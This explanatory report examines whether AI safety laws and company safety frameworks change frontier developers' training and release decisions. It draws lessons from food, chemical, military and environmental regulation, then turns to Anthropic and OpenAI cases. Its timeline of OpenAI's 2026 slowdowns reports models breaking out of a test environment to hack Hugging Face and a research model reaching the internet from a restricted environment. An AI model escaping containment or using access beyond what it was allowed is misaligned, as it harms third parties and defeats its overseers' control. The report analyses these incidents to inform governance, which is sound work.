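# Making safety requirements in AI law bind development and release decisions

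## What does it mean for a safety requirement to bind a release decision?

Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require the developers of the most capable AI models to write safety plans, assess whether their models could cause severe harm, and report on both. Lawmakers were concerned about a few large dangers, such as a model helping a person with little training make a biological weapon, or escaping the control of the people running it. A plan or an assessment reduces these dangers only if it changes what the developer does with the model.

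These models are usually called frontier models, and lawmakers have mostly defined them by the computing power used to train them. California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the first run. The EU presumes a serious risk from 10^25 operations, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. Computing power is a rough proxy for danger. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports his post. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong,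 reports that Anthropic has clarified that its figure includes the later stages of training, which California also counts. The largest Claude models may still exceed California's threshold. But a model below a threshold escapes the duties tied to it, however capable the model is, and for this sort of reason *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes regulating the company instead of the model.

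A safety framework is a published document in which a developer explains how it assesses and responds to severe risks from its models. Companies began publishing these voluntarily in 2023. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve describe safeguards against misuse and some arrangement for accountability. Eleven cover protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Nine define capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards or a halt. Nine give conditions for stopping a release, and eight give conditions for stopping development.

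Most frameworks centre on what the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls if-then commitments, in which a company commits to applying certain protections if tests show that a model has a certain ability. OpenAI, for example, has a "High" threshold for models that give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and it promises safeguards before releasing such a model. Its higher "Critical" threshold calls for safeguards during development too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) put a model at the Critical level for the first time, for its hacking ability. Most thresholds are stated in words rather than numbers. xAI is an exception, requiring that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted biology and chemistry questions.

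### The decisions, in order

Release gets most of the attention, but a company makes several decisions about a model before then. The first is whether to start a training run, which is long, expensive and planned well ahead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the law at first require companies to notify the government before a frontier run, later require a risk assessment, and eventually perhaps require permission, as for a rocket launch. The model can't be tested before it exists, so a rule at this stage has to rely on forecasts.

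Once a training run is under way, the developer can test unfinished versions of the model and must repeatedly decide whether to continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards for good answers. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, discusses an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Companies would adopt common limits on measures such as how well the raw model predicts text, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard.

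The next stage is internal use, when the company's own staff may use the model to write code or help build its successor, sometimes long before any customer sees it. 机器之心 identified three internal models on Anthropic's charts, from August, September and November 2026, none of which the company had released by 5 December. An unreleased model can still be stolen or evade its overseers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* therefore treats internal deployment as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring, between research in sealed environments and external deployment.

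Release means making the model available to people outside the company. Statutes call this deployment. California's definition excludes giving the model to an outsider mainly for development or evaluation, so a company can have outsiders test a model without having "deployed" it.

After release, the company still has to decide whether to keep the model available. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made part of that decision for Anthropic by ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes. A company that has published a model's weights can no longer make this decision, because other people hold copies.

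As a model gets closer to release, the company knows more about it but has also spent more money on it. A rule that applies only at release therefore takes effect when the evidence is best but resistance is also strongest.

### Five kinds of legal duty

A legislature that wants to influence these decisions can choose among several kinds of duty. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, with invented examples.

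| Kind of duty | What the company must do | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Publish or report information | "Publish the safety test results for each new model on the day of its release." |
| Process duty | Carry out a step, whatever its result | "Test each new model for help with biological weapons before release." |
| Duty to follow one's own plan | Comply with the framework that the company wrote | "Do what your published safety framework promises." |
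| Outcome standard | Keep the risk within a limit set by law | "Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of mass casualties." |
| Prior approval | Wait for an authority's permission | "Do not release a model until the regulator has certified it." |

The duties are ordered by how much each leaves to the company. Under a disclosure duty, a company may publish alarming results and release the model the same day. A process duty adds work, but the company can still release the model after running the test and filing the result. A duty to follow the company's own plan can stop a release, but only if the company wrote a plan that would stop it. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill behind California's law prescribed no particular standards for the plans.

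Under an outcome standard, the law sets how much risk is acceptable. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) proposes one for Britain, under which companies may not impose intolerable risks on society in developing or deploying frontier systems. In practice, though, the company often decides first what "intolerable" means for a particular model, and a regulator or court decides much later. Under prior approval, officials make that judgement before the company may go ahead. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses aircraft as one precedent, because the US aviation authority certifies a design before a manufacturer may produce copies of it. The paper considers similar approval requirements for training a model, releasing its weights and opening access to it.

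This ranking compares rules as written, and their order may differ in practice. A regulator that certifies every model without reading the application changes less than a disclosure duty whose reports customers and insurers read. Statutes also combine different kinds of rules. California's, for example, requires developers to disclose information and to follow their own plans.

### What "binding" means

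A requirement binds if the company would have acted differently without it, given the same model and the same competitors. A company can therefore comply fully with a requirement that does not bind, just as a lorry that cannot go faster than 90 always complies with a speed limit of 120.

Nobody can directly observe how a safety requirement changed a release decision, because we can't see what the same company would have done without it. The evidence has to be indirect. For example, a company might move a launch date after a test result, create a budget for safeguards after a law passes, or treat two similar models differently when they fall on opposite sides of a legal threshold.

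The length of a safety file is poor evidence of whether a safety requirement bound the release decision. Two companies might each publish 200 pages of assessments with a new model. At one, managers fixed the launch date in spring and asked for the file in summer, and no result in it could have moved the date. At the other, an early draft showed that the model gave too much help with toxins, and the company spent three months retraining it. Both final files report an acceptable risk. A short file doesn't show that the requirement failed to bind, either, since a company that dropped a dangerous feature early has little to write about it.

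A requirement can also bind without visibly halting a release. A company that knows in January that it may not release a certain kind of model without strong filters can hire the engineers in February and launch in September as planned. The requirement changed how the company spent its money for most of a year, but outsiders see an ordinary launch. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that new models had crossed a capability threshold, and applied heightened safeguards as a precaution. Voluntary frameworks may have bound those decisions with no release cancelled, or the companies may have wanted the safeguards anyway because they feared a scandal.

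A company may delay a model because it is short of computing power and give safety as the reason, so a delay attributed to safety doesn't prove that a safety requirement caused it. A requirement can also bind without making anyone safer. A developer that shrinks a training run to stay just under a legal threshold has changed its behaviour, but its model may be no less dangerous.

### Five conditions, and one launch

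Since the comparison is so hard to observe, it helps to ask whether a legal mechanism is built in such a way that it could bind. Five conditions matter most:

1. The standard is not the company's to rewrite at will.
2. It applies before the decision.
3. Someone other than the launch team judges compliance.
4. People outside the company can see the facts.
5. Breach costs more than delay.

A conscientious company may keep to a rule that meets none of these. The conditions are for the company that would rather not.

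Larkfield, an invented developer, plans to release a model on 1 October. The law requires it to follow its own framework, in which it has promised that if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, it will release the model only behind a filter that lets through at most 1 in 100 dangerous requests. On 1 September, test results show that the model could give a novice this help and that the filter lets through 1 in 10 dangerous requests. The engineers need ten weeks to fix the filter, which would delay the release by 40 days, to 10 November. Each day of delay costs $5 million.

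The easiest way for Larkfield to get around its limit is to edit the framework. If its policy staff change "1 in 100" to "1 in 10", the October release complies. Actual frameworks leave room for something like this. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, its own staff propose changes and its legal department runs the process. Boards within the OpenAI group receive material changes for oversight, and the company publishes them, with reasons, within 30 days. Frameworks do have to change because tests go out of date quickly, but it is a problem if a company can loosen a rule for a model that was about to break it. A law could let Larkfield change its limit only for future models, or require a regulator's consent to the change.

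The date of the test matters nearly as much. By September Larkfield has booked the advertising and signed up customers. If the law had required the same test when training ended, on 1 July, the engineers would have finished the filter on 9 September and the release could have gone ahead on time. A duty that a company can meet on launch day, such as California's transparency report, comes too late to prompt such a fix before release.

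Suppose the framework stays as it is and the head of product decides whether 1 in 10 is close enough "in view of our other safeguards". They would probably decide that it is. Companies have partly dealt with this problem. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a standing internal safety group with its own remit makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. But the executives who make the final decision are also responsible for revenue. Larkfield would need a reviewer who has no stake in the October date and has the power to refuse the release.

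Even an honest reviewer's finding can stay inside the company. Larkfield might publish a single sentence saying that its safeguards met its internal criteria, and no outsider could tell that the filter leaks. Bengio and colleagues found that outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because there is little public information and no standardised external auditing. Outsiders have not even known reliably which models are large enough for the law to cover. In the post that 机器之心 reported, McCandlish remarked that people often overestimate the computing power behind Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world cannot see what happens inside AI labs, and says the company plans to embed independent evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.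 Such an evaluator at Larkfield could read the filter's test logs.

If *p* is the chance that the authorities catch and punish a breach, *L* is what the punishment costs the company, and *D* is the cost of delay, a company that considers only money will comply when *p* × *L* is greater than *D*. Larkfield would lose $5 million a day for 40 days, so *D* is $200 million. If it has a one-in-four chance of paying a $20 million fine, breaking the law has an expected cost of only $5 million, so Larkfield releases the leaky model. At the same odds, *L* would have to exceed $800 million for Larkfield to comply. Few legislatures set fines that high, but an order to withdraw the model, or a lawsuit after a disaster, might cost that much. Better detection also helps, because doubling *p* halves the penalty needed to make a company comply.

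If all five conditions hold, Larkfield's managers learn of the leak in July. They cannot edit the limit, and they do not expect the reviewer to overlook it. They also know that an outsider will see the logs and that a breach would cost them more than the repair. So they assign the engineers to fix the filter that week. Larkfield releases the model on 1 October, as planned, with a filter that lets through 1 request in 100 and a safety file about as long as the one it would have published anyway.

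## Why do safety rules turn into paperwork, and when do they not?

A government can order a company to study a danger, write its own rules for controlling it, and keep records, rather than prescribe the controls itself. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) named this approach and compared its use in American food plants, chemical plants and factories that use toxic substances.

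Regulators usually have two simpler options. They can prescribe equipment, such as a particular filter, which works well when firms are alike. Or they can limit the result, such as the amount of a chemical leaving a chimney, which works well when someone can measure it cheaply. Neither option suits food and chemical plants. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) observed that even juice makers differ in their ingredients, techniques and buildings. A laboratory can test meat for bacteria, but the meat may have to leave the plant before the results arrive. Major chemical accidents are so rare that a clean record is weak evidence of a safe plant. A firm's engineers know its weak points better than any inspector, so the law is meant to use their knowledge.

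Officials who can't tell which precautions a plant needs will also struggle to judge whether the plant's own list of precautions is a good one, but they can much more easily check whether a list exists.

In the 1990s American regulators imposed a system of this kind on meat, poultry and seafood plants. Each plant must write a plan that lists the hazards at each stage of production, identifies the points where it can control them, and sets a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature. It must then check that it stays within those limits, correct any failure and keep records. The plant chooses the limits itself and can start using the plan without the government's approval.

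### What a company gains by planning badly

Coglianese and Lazer model the company's choice in two stages. First the company decides whether to plan seriously, at a cost *C*. Planning shows it the net gain or loss *M* from carrying out the plan, and it then decides whether to do so. Without a law, the company plans if the gain it expects, E(*M*), is greater than *C*, and it acts if *M* is positive. What the state needs to enforce depends on which of these steps the company would take anyway.

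| Does planning look worth its cost to the company? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the state has to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan |
| No | No | Both |

Coglianese and Lazer think companies most often lack both incentives. A food plant has some reason to avoid making its customers sick, but investigators can rarely trace an illness to one plant, so the plant bears only part of the cost of its mistakes.

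If the state lets companies decide whether to plan but then holds them to whatever they write, they may choose not to plan. Coglianese and Lazer give an example. Suppose a company sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal an improvement worth $1 million to it. The expected gain is $100,000, so the company will plan if planning costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal something that helps only the public, and that the regulator would then force the company to spend $2 million on it. The company now expects to lose $100,000, so it doesn't plan, and the public also loses the improvement that would have paid for itself.

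If the law requires planning as well, the company has to look for hazards, but it can look carelessly or leave out findings that would be expensive to act on. The law has the company write the plan because insiders would notice hazards that nobody else would, but those hazards are also the easiest to leave out.

The early record of the food rules fits this account. The FDA inspected fish processors only once a year and usually examined the plan for a single product line. The line wasn't running on about half of these visits, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most fish processors still had plans that did not comply.

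The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees meat and poultry, had inspectors in every plant all the time. But they generally lacked the training to judge whether a plan covered the right hazards, and could check only whether the staff followed it. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, and in 42 of those the hazard analysis was incomplete. The department reviewed fewer than 1% of the plants it oversaw, and if it chose ones it already suspected, the rate across all plants was lower. Still, an inspector who checks only whether staff follow the plan can pass a plant whose hazard analysis is incomplete.

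### How courts come to accept procedures as proof

The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a similar problem in the courts. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but was vague about what an employer had to do to prevent it. Employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures and formal systems for evaluating staff. Lawyers told their clients that these measures would protect them from lawsuits, and the measures spread until most people thought of them as normal parts of a well-run company. Judges then began to treat them as evidence that an employer was fair. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues) describes how the companies subject to a law gradually shape what judges think it requires.

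This is symbolic compliance, and it can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The personnel manager and the judge may both believe in the grievance procedure.

For *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) had trained law students read a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on workplace discrimination from 1965 to 1999 and record how the judge treated each of the employer's procedures. A judge "deferred" to a procedure if they treated it as a sign of non-discrimination without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it wasn't. In one case, an employee said that her supervisor had harassed her. Her employer's policy required her to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing. The court acknowledged this but wrote that "any reasonable policy will do" and ruled for the employer.

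Each procedure that a judge deferred to without examining it cut the employee's odds of winning anything by about two-thirds. When a judge examined a procedure and found it adequate, the odds fell by about 70%. Employers therefore gained almost as much from an unexamined procedure as from one that had passed examination. The researchers found no deference in federal appeals court opinions before 1980, but by the mid-1990s it appeared in almost 30% of opinions.

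The study can't show that deference caused these results, because a judge who has already decided for the employer may mention the grievance procedure to support the ruling. Krieger and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because the pattern held when they compared opinions by the same judge, and it was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tend to favour employees. They add that the direction of cause matters less than it might seem, because either way other employers read the rulings and learn that an ineffective procedure may protect them in court.

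In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), Kimberly Krawiec is more suspicious of companies' motives. In 1991 the United States adopted sentencing guidelines for organisations that commit federal crimes. A court multiplies a base fine by a number between 0.05 and 4, depending on how blameworthy the organisation is. An "effective" compliance programme can reduce the fine by up to 60%. Its expected features include a written code of conduct, staff training, monitoring, a way to report violations and a senior person in charge.

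Any company can buy a compliance programme. Krawiec argues that courts can't easily tell a working programme from an imitation, especially when they look only after something has gone wrong. A company that profits from breaking the law can thus set up a programme, carry on as before and expect a smaller fine if it is caught. Managers may also gain from misconduct while shareholders bear most of the consequences. Companies that want to obey the law have to buy programmes too, even if they don't need them, because a court may punish them more harshly without one.

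Companies and their advisers also influenced the rules. Early drafts of the guidelines had no discount for compliance programmes, and business groups lobbied hard for one. Some people in the ethics-consulting business joked that the result would keep ethics consultants fully employed.

Krawiec doesn't think most managers are crooks, and she acknowledges that many use their programmes in earnest. One of her own figures also complicates her argument. From 1994 to 2001, courts reduced the sentences of only two convicted organisations because they had an effective programme, so courts can't have rewarded many sham programmes. The prospect of a reduced sentence still changed what companies bought. In a survey of corporate ethics officers in 2000, 53% said the guidelines had a lot of influence on their organisation's commitment to ethics. Having a programme may also help a company when prosecutors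 decide whether to charge it.

### The Nimrod safety case

An organisation can also produce empty paperwork without trying to mislead anyone outside. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod surveillance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, a document that sets out the argument and evidence that a system is acceptably safe. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated how this document had failed and published his findings in 2009 as *The Nimrod Review*.

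The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had written the safety case together, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was full of errors and missed the main dangers, including fire risks from a duct and from a modification for in-flight refuelling. In his view, competent work would have identified these risks and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

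He traced the failure to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. To an engineer who already believes that an aircraft is safe, a safety case looks like collecting evidence for that belief, and there is little reason to spend a week tracing where leaking fuel might run. The aircraft was also already in service, so a serious finding would have meant grounding or repairing it, while a reassuring one let everybody carry on.

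Haddon-Cave (2017) later spoke of a culture of "paper safety" in the military. He complained of documents that were too long and obscure, routine outsourcing, a lack of input from operators, and audits that checked only whether people had followed the process. He had recommended calling the documents "risk cases", which would at least prompt the writers to look for danger. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) particularly welcomed the government's decision to create an independent authority for military airworthiness.

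The Nimrod disaster is good evidence of how a safety case can go wrong, but not of how often safety cases do. When a safety case leads engineers to replace a dangerous duct, there is no crash and no public inquiry. Sujan and colleagues (2016) note that several industries accept safety cases as a disciplined way to manage risk, but they also cite studies that found a lack of evidence that safety cases are effective as a tool of regulatory oversight.

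### Environmental reviews and the ski resort

In the Nimrod case, the people writing the document failed to find the danger. A rule can also let a decision-maker find the danger, describe it accurately and go ahead. The US National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement before taking a major action that would significantly affect the environment. In the 1980s the US Forest Service was considering a permit for a ski resort in a national forest in Washington State. The resort threatened a large herd of mule deer. Local residents sued, and an appeals court ruled that the agency needed a complete plan for reducing the harm before it could issue the permit.

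The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). It held that the Forest Service had to discuss ways of reducing the harm but didn't have to adopt any of them, so the Act imposes a process duty and no outcome standard. The Court wrote that the Act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action." Under the Act, the Forest Service could have decided that the skiing justified losing the entire deer herd, as long as it had followed the procedure.

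Researchers have nevertheless found that these reviews change some projects. Serge Taylor studied the Forest Service and the US Army Corps of Engineers in *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984). The agencies had hired biologists and other environmental specialists to write the statements, and these specialists began to influence the projects themselves. They had more influence because outside groups could challenge a poor statement in court, so an engineer who ignored the staff biologist risked losing a year to a lawsuit.

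The wish to avoid paperwork can lead agencies to add protections to a project, as the legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen described in *Toward a Smarter NEPA* (2002). An agency that expects a project to do significant harm must write a full statement, which is slow and expensive. Agencies therefore often add protective measures until they can say that the expected harm is no longer significant, and write a much shorter document instead. Karkkainen complained that agencies rarely check afterwards whether anyone carried out the measures or whether they worked.

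Other evidence is less encouraging. In 1997 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the Act, reviewed the Act's first 25 years. It concluded that the Act had made agencies take environmental effects more seriously, but that agencies sometimes treated the statement as an end in itself and often began the review too late for it to have its full effect. By then an agency may have already chosen the site and promised the project to local politicians. The threat of a lawsuit also weakened in 2025, when the Supreme Court, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, told judges to defer substantially to agencies about the scope and detail of their reviews.

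It's hard to say how large the overall effect has been, because the Act applied to all federal agencies from the start. Researchers have no comparable agencies outside the Act, so they rely mostly on case studies and the opinions of people involved.

### Planning laws that cut pollution

State laws on toxic chemicals offer a better comparison. Massachusetts, for example, requires factories that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to study how they use them and write a plan for using less. A state-authorised planner must certify the plan, but the factory doesn't have to carry it out, and the public never sees it. Everything so far suggests that such a law would achieve very little.

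Yet Coglianese and Lazer cite a survey in which about 80% of factories reported carrying out at least some of their planned projects. Massachusetts claimed that the law was at least partly responsible for a 41% fall in the use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999, and for an 87% fall in emissions. These figures alone are weak evidence of the law's effect, because many other New England states also cut their emissions faster than the national average, including states without such a law.

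*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) dealt with this problem by comparing states. Fourteen states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals, mostly in the early 1990s. Bennear followed about 31,000 manufacturing plants over time and compared the change in emissions at plants subject to a planning law with the change at other plants. This removes the effect of anything that changed nationwide, such as new federal rules or cheaper cleaning methods. Plants under the planning laws cut their toxic releases by roughly 30% more than the others. The difference lasted for about six years after a state adopted its law and then faded.

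*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* used differences in when states adopted pollution-prevention programmes, and also found strong evidence that such programmes can affect how much pollution plants release.

Both results have weaknesses. States that pass planning laws may differ in other ways, such as having voters who care more about pollution and officials who inspect more often. Factories also report their own releases, and only for chemicals they use above a set amount, so a plant that drops just below that limit looks as if it has stopped polluting. Still, this evidence is better than the evidence for most of the failures described above, which comes from single cases or lacks a comparison group.

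A plan that nobody has to follow can reduce pollution, most likely because the factory was wasting money. A company that lets solvent evaporate has to buy more solvent. Its managers may never have looked for the leak, because searching takes staff time and might turn up nothing. Once the law has made them search, they will usually make a cheap repair if they find one. In the table above, this is a company for which planning doesn't look worthwhile but carrying out the plan does. Massachusetts designed its law for such companies. Its environmental agency tells factories that the planning process should help them find reductions that make economic sense.

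The law's weakness may even have helped. Since the state couldn't force a factory to carry out its plan, and neighbours couldn't read it, the people writing it had less reason to hide an expensive option. The effect faded after a few years, perhaps because a factory can fix a leaking solvent tank only once, and after it has made the cheap repairs, the remaining ones cost more than they save. Or the staff may simply have begun copying the previous plan.

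### What separates the successes from the failures

The biggest difference is whether the company gains from acting on what it finds. Planning was enough for the solvent leak because the repair saved money. It wouldn't be enough for a meat plant that discovers a source of contamination that is expensive to fix and that no one else is likely to trace. When a finding is bad for the company, somebody else has to be able to tell that the company has missed or ignored it.

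The simplest way to do this is to require a plan and also measure the result. The USDA combined its planning rules with tests for *Salmonella* in meat, and set limits on how much the tests could find. An inspector who couldn't judge a plan could still see from the tests that it wasn't working. After the rules took effect, *Salmonella* became about 10% to 60% less common in every kind of meat the department reported on. There was no comparison group, so we don't know how much of this decline the planning or the testing caused. An appeals court later ruled that the department's *Salmonella* limits exceeded its legal authority, partly because they counted bacteria already on the meat when it reached the plant.

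Krieger and colleagues cite research showing a similar pattern among employers. Diversity training and evaluations did little for women and minorities at work, but hiring and promotion goals with timetables, for which the government held the employer accountable, increased the number of women and minorities in management. Both approaches involve plenty of documents, but a goal with a deadline lets an outsider see when the employer has failed.

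Sometimes a regulator can't measure the result until it is too late, as with a chemical explosion, and has to judge the company's plan instead. That takes more expertise than most regulators have hired. Coglianese and Lazer suggest getting involved before the company has committed itself. Canada approves fish processors' plans in advance, for example, while the FDA, which had less money for each plant, reviewed them afterwards. Private auditors can add expertise, but they have a reason to go easy on the clients who pay them, as an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat later confirmed.

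More detailed rules would also make a plan easier to check. Massachusetts asks factories to make a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways to use fewer toxic chemicals, and an inspector can hardly prove that an effort was unreasonable. The US Environmental Protection Agency lists what a chemical plant's operating instructions must cover, such as emergency shutdown and what happens if staff depart from the normal procedure, so an inspector can see at once if a topic is missing. But the longer the list, the more the staff will write to satisfy it instead of thinking about their own plant, and the less the law gains from their knowledge.

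It isn't clear how well the chemical rules have worked. Coglianese and Lazer report that damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997. But the main federal rule on workplace chemical accidents dates from 1992, and the Environmental Protection Agency's rule from 1996, so half of that decade had passed before either existed.

Adding an independent reviewer is not enough either. The Nimrod safety case had one, QinetiQ, which failed to prevent the result. A reviewer needs enough time and knowledge to find what the writers missed, and some way to make them deal with it. The environmental specialists Taylor studied were ordinary employees of the agencies, and so less independent than QinetiQ. But they worked on projects that could still change, and their colleagues knew that ignoring them could lead to a lawsuit.

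AI developers will often fix safety flaws that also annoy their customers, and a duty to test and plan may be enough for those flaws. But a developer has little to gain from discovering that its next model is too dangerous to release on time, so a law that only requires a safety file gives it little reason to look hard for such dangers.

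## Have company safety frameworks ever changed what was trained or released?

Companies published safety frameworks before any law required them to, so there is already some record of how they act under them. Between May 2025 and November 2026, developers added safeguards to new models, kept some models from the public, postponed releases and stopped training runs. It is less clear how often a framework caused these decisions. A company may also slow down because its model has just hacked another organization or person, because it is short of computing power, or because its president has a White House visit the next day.

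### Claude Opus 4

As of May 2025, Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. Some of these protections make the model's weights harder to steal, and the rest make the released model harder to misuse.

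Anthropic was then about to release Claude Opus 4, its most capable model so far. It had ruled out that earlier models crossed the threshold, but it could not do so for Opus 4, although its tests did not establish that the model had crossed it. On 22 May it released Opus 4 with the ASL-3 protections as a precaution. These included classifiers, separate AI systems that read requests and answers as they appear and block help with such weapons. It released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, the same day under its older, lighter protections.

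The framework probably mattered here. An October 2024 entry in the policy's public log (Anthropic, 2026) describes the ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic's teams were already building: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring of conversations, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). Anthropic called these plans non-binding, but its engineers were working on the safeguards seven months before the company needed them. Anthropic also followed the framework's threshold in treating Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differently, whereas a company that only wanted to look careful might have given both models the same protections.

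Anthropic also had reasons outside its framework to take these measures. Model weights are among its most valuable property, so it had commercial reasons to guard them. The classifiers covered a narrow set of topics, so few paying customers would run into them. A company without a framework might also have put a filter only on the model it was worried about.

On 14 May, eight days before it released Opus 4 under the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic also amended a footnote so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. The framework seems to have determined which safeguards Opus 4 received and when work on them began, but there is no public evidence that it changed the launch date.

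In February 2026 Anthropic faced a similar doubt about whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had passed the threshold for automating AI research in its policy. Once a model passed that threshold, the company had to write a case explaining the risk that the model would pursue goals of its own and how the company had reduced that risk. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. But it acknowledged that this was becoming harder to establish and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Since the main consequence of passing the threshold was a written argument, the threshold was never very likely to delay a release.

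### Claude Mythos

Anthropic restricted a model much more severely in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic decided not to offer it to the general public. The company gave access to a limited group of technology companies and other organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similarly capable model.

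But the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this, as Anthropic said in the safety document it published with the model. The policy set formal thresholds for weapons and automated AI research, but not for hacking. Anthropic had rewritten the policy in February, weakening its promise to pause, and clarified on 2 April that it was still free to pause development when the policy did not require it. Its decision about releasing Mythos was voluntary in the same way.

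Anthropic's Mythos model shows that a company may give up sales for a time even when no rule requires it. Anthropic had much to lose if criminals used the model to attack a hospital. An expensive model is also easier to serve to a small group than to millions of people, and a model too dangerous to sell attracts a lot of publicity.

### OpenAI slows Astra

OpenAI's slowdowns later that year are harder to untangle, because they followed both accidents and a framework threshold.

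| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI models break out of a test environment and hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, has Critical hacking ability |
| 18 August | It discloses a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning and says its largest planned run is still on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts the large run |
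| 1 September | It rates Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | It releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September | A research model reaches the internet from a restricted environment, and OpenAI pauses its most advanced training |
| 28 September | It delays the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | It resumes training |

The Critical threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the rule that applied in August, covers development as well as release. A model crosses the threshold for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

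OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. The post and its companions give enough detail to partly separate the two reasons. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI's later account also places this pause after the incident and says it was meant to harden the training infrastructure. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also links the pause to the incident, and notes that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest runs were on hold.

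Other measures followed the threshold more closely. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause on internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI also began to monitor every use of Astra with tools. It had required this monitoring only in reinforcement learning and evaluations for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated one level lower. Eleven days after the announcement, a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to the more secure systems.

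OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of whatever it was monitoring. The company also reported that the new security standards brought high costs and delayed its research.

The released product changed too. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in tests that used jailbreaks to seek help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities, and people who defend computer systems were to get access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt ordinary customers' legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to security.

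OpenAI released Astra 27 days after it announced its concern. It has said it delayed "parts of Astra's development and release", but it hasn't said when it originally planned to release the model, so the delay could have been a few days or a month.

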